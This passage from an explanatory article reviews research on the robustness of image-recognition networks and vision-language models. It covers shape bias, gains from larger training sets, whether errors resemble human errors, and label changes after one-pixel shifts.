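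The diet also made the networks more robust. Accuracy roughly doubled under severe noise, blur or bad weather, and tripled or quadrupled under severe damage to image quality, such as heavy compression. Against one standard adversarial attack, accuracy rose from 11 to 39 per cent, but the attack was very weak. Its limit of 0.001, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, is about a quarter of one brightness level, while the attacks on Huang and colleagues' feedback network allowed changes of about eight levels.

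The shape bias was weaker when the network was trained on the ages in shuffled order instead of from youngest to oldest, so the benefit didn't come only from added variety. Most of the benefit came from contrast. With contrast alone, the network reached a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for sharpness alone and 0.85 for all three.

A high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise an overall shape. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in which the parts of a scene form a larger object, such as a city whose buildings make up the outline of a cat. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with swapped textures, which gives a high shape bias, recognised only 14 per cent of these shapes, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36 per cent for the best network trained on the diet. GPT-4o recognised 15 per cent, but its prompt asked only for one of ImageNet's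 1,000 labels and didn't mention a hidden shape.

### More pictures

The simplest remedy is to train on more pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Training set size had the largest effect on robustness. Standard convolutional networks trained on up to 940 million pictures did better than a vision transformer trained on about one million. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets.

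Five adversarially trained networks had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the other models, but those with more adversarial training performed worse on ordinary distortions. A network can evidently rely on shape without being robust.

In the comparison with people, participants again saw each image for only 200 milliseconds before a mask, and the researchers acknowledge that people might do better with more time. The results therefore show that a single pass can match a person's brief look, but they don't show whether it can match a person who looks again.

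Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, came closer to that test. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds with each picture, enough for several fixations. They also replaced distortions such as blur, noise and compression, which already appear in pictures collected from the web, because a model that copes with these may have seen them in training. The new distortions were deliberately strange, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with stickers.

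The best models were far more accurate than the best people on pictures covered with stickers or geometric shapes, and on pictures divided into light and dark squares. The two were about equally accurate on mosaics, digital glitches and pictures rebuilt from bent vertical lines, though people beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines. The comparison favours the models because it takes the best of 58 models but the best of only 19 people for each condition. Still, having time for a second look didn't give people a general advantage.

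Li and colleagues also retrained a large vision transformer on 336,000 other pictures with the same distortions, to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information. The table shows the percentage of pictures the retrained model classified correctly.

| Distortion | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
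| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |

After training, the network could use the information in a single pass. But it was trained on the same distortions that appeared in the test, so its scores are little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

### Different mistakes

A model can match people's accuracy and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

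$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

A person and a model agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, they will agree on 68 per cent of pictures by chance, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, which is halfway from 68 per cent to 100, κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

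More accurate models made more human-like errors on only five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes. In the newer study by Li and colleagues, κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for the older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become more accurate through strategies unlike those of people, which probably include using clues from the background.

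*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2021 data after grouping the distortions by how difficult people found them. Agreement about errors means little when people can't recognise the picture, and in 11 of the 65 conditions they did no better than guessing. At the difficulty levels where the comparison was meaningful, people generally agreed with one another about which pictures were hard more than they agreed with any type of model. Vision-language models came closest most consistently. For moderate distortions, several models nearly matched people in which wrong label they chose.

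Longer viewing time can't easily explain these differences, since people in the 2021 experiments saw each image only briefly before the mask. Fast recurrence could still contribute, and so could people's different visual experience over a lifetime.

### One pixel to the side

A network can also change its answer when the picture is only shifted. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, traced much of this sensitivity to downsampling, in which a layer keeps only some positions of a feature map, such as every second one.

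The table shows one row of a feature map as the picture moves one pixel to the left. A detector responds with 1 where it finds its feature, and the network later adds up the responses. The last three rows show what happens if the network blurs the responses before downsampling.

| Step | Original picture | Shifted picture | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
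| Keep every second value | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Blur the responses instead | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Then keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Then pass on only values above 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 0 and 6 |

Without the blur, the feature disappears from the original picture but remains in the shifted one. Blurring makes the totals equal, but the difference returns when a later step discards weak responses, as happens in most networks.

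Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changed a network's most probable label. The label changed up to about 30 per cent of the time when they shrank photographs and placed them on a black background. When they cropped photographs as in training, it changed between 5 and 14 per cent of the time for five of the networks.

The networks were trained on crops from random positions, which should have taught them to ignore such shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that the networks had learned to do so mainly for typical photographs, such as a close-up of a dog's face in the centre of the frame. For unusual photographs, the label still changed almost 30 per cent of the time.

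Richard Zhang proposed the blurring remedy in 2019. In Azulay and Weiss's tests, networks with this change still switched labels about 15 per cent of the time on shrunken photographs. Removing downsampling worked perfectly on the small pictures in CIFAR-10, with no real loss of accuracy, but it takes too much computation for large photographs.

Some of the problem also remains in models trained on far more data. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two large models that many other systems build on. They shifted pictures by one pixel, as if the camera had turned slightly, so that one row or column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered. For about 40 per cent of pictures, at least one such shift changed the model's internal description enough that a different picture became the closest match. The labels were much more stable. For DINOv2,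 a one-pixel shift could change the label of only 6.5 per cent of pictures.

One remedy for this sensitivity to small shifts is to choose a crop before the network runs. A fixed filter scores every possible crop, and the network receives only the highest-scoring one. If the picture shifts by a pixel, the chosen crop usually shifts with it, so the network gets exactly the same pixels. Even a random filter works, because the choice only has to be consistent. For DINOv2, the share of pictures whose label could change with a one-pixel shift fell from 6.5 to about 1.3 per cent, while accuracy dropped from 84.1 to between 82.4 and 82.7 per cent.

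The filter selects the crop without recognising anything in the picture, and the network runs only once, so this method isn't a second glance.

Sensitivity to position could help explain why the elephant's label changed as the elephant moved around the living room, but it doesn't explain as well why the detector stopped finding a cup that hadn't moved.

### What is left

The networks in these studies all stayed single-pass, so a network can become much less brittle without a second glance. A second glance might have helped too, but none of the studies compared the two remedies on the same pictures.

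In most of the tests, the network also had to classify images with one main object, so the results don't show whether better training stops one object from interfering with the detection of another. Zlotnikov and colleagues' retrained detector did have to find objects in whole scenes, and it improved only modestly on ordinary photographs.

Harmless changes to a picture also affect vision-language models, despite their enormous training sets. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, often gave a different answer when a picture moved by a few pixels. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), the small model Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer for about 38 per cent of pictures after at least one of a set of edits that kept the picture's meaning. A single edit would affect fewer pictures.

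Downsampling can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 study found that rewording the question could also change the answer. Rewording doesn't change the picture, so some of the instability must arise when the model combines the picture with the text. Running the vision encoder again on the same picture would not remove that instability.

The instability may still be useful for deciding when to look again. In the same study, the pattern of stable and unstable answers from small open models predicted, with high precision, whether a much larger model's answer was correct. This check needs several extra runs but doesn't depend on the larger model's own confidence.
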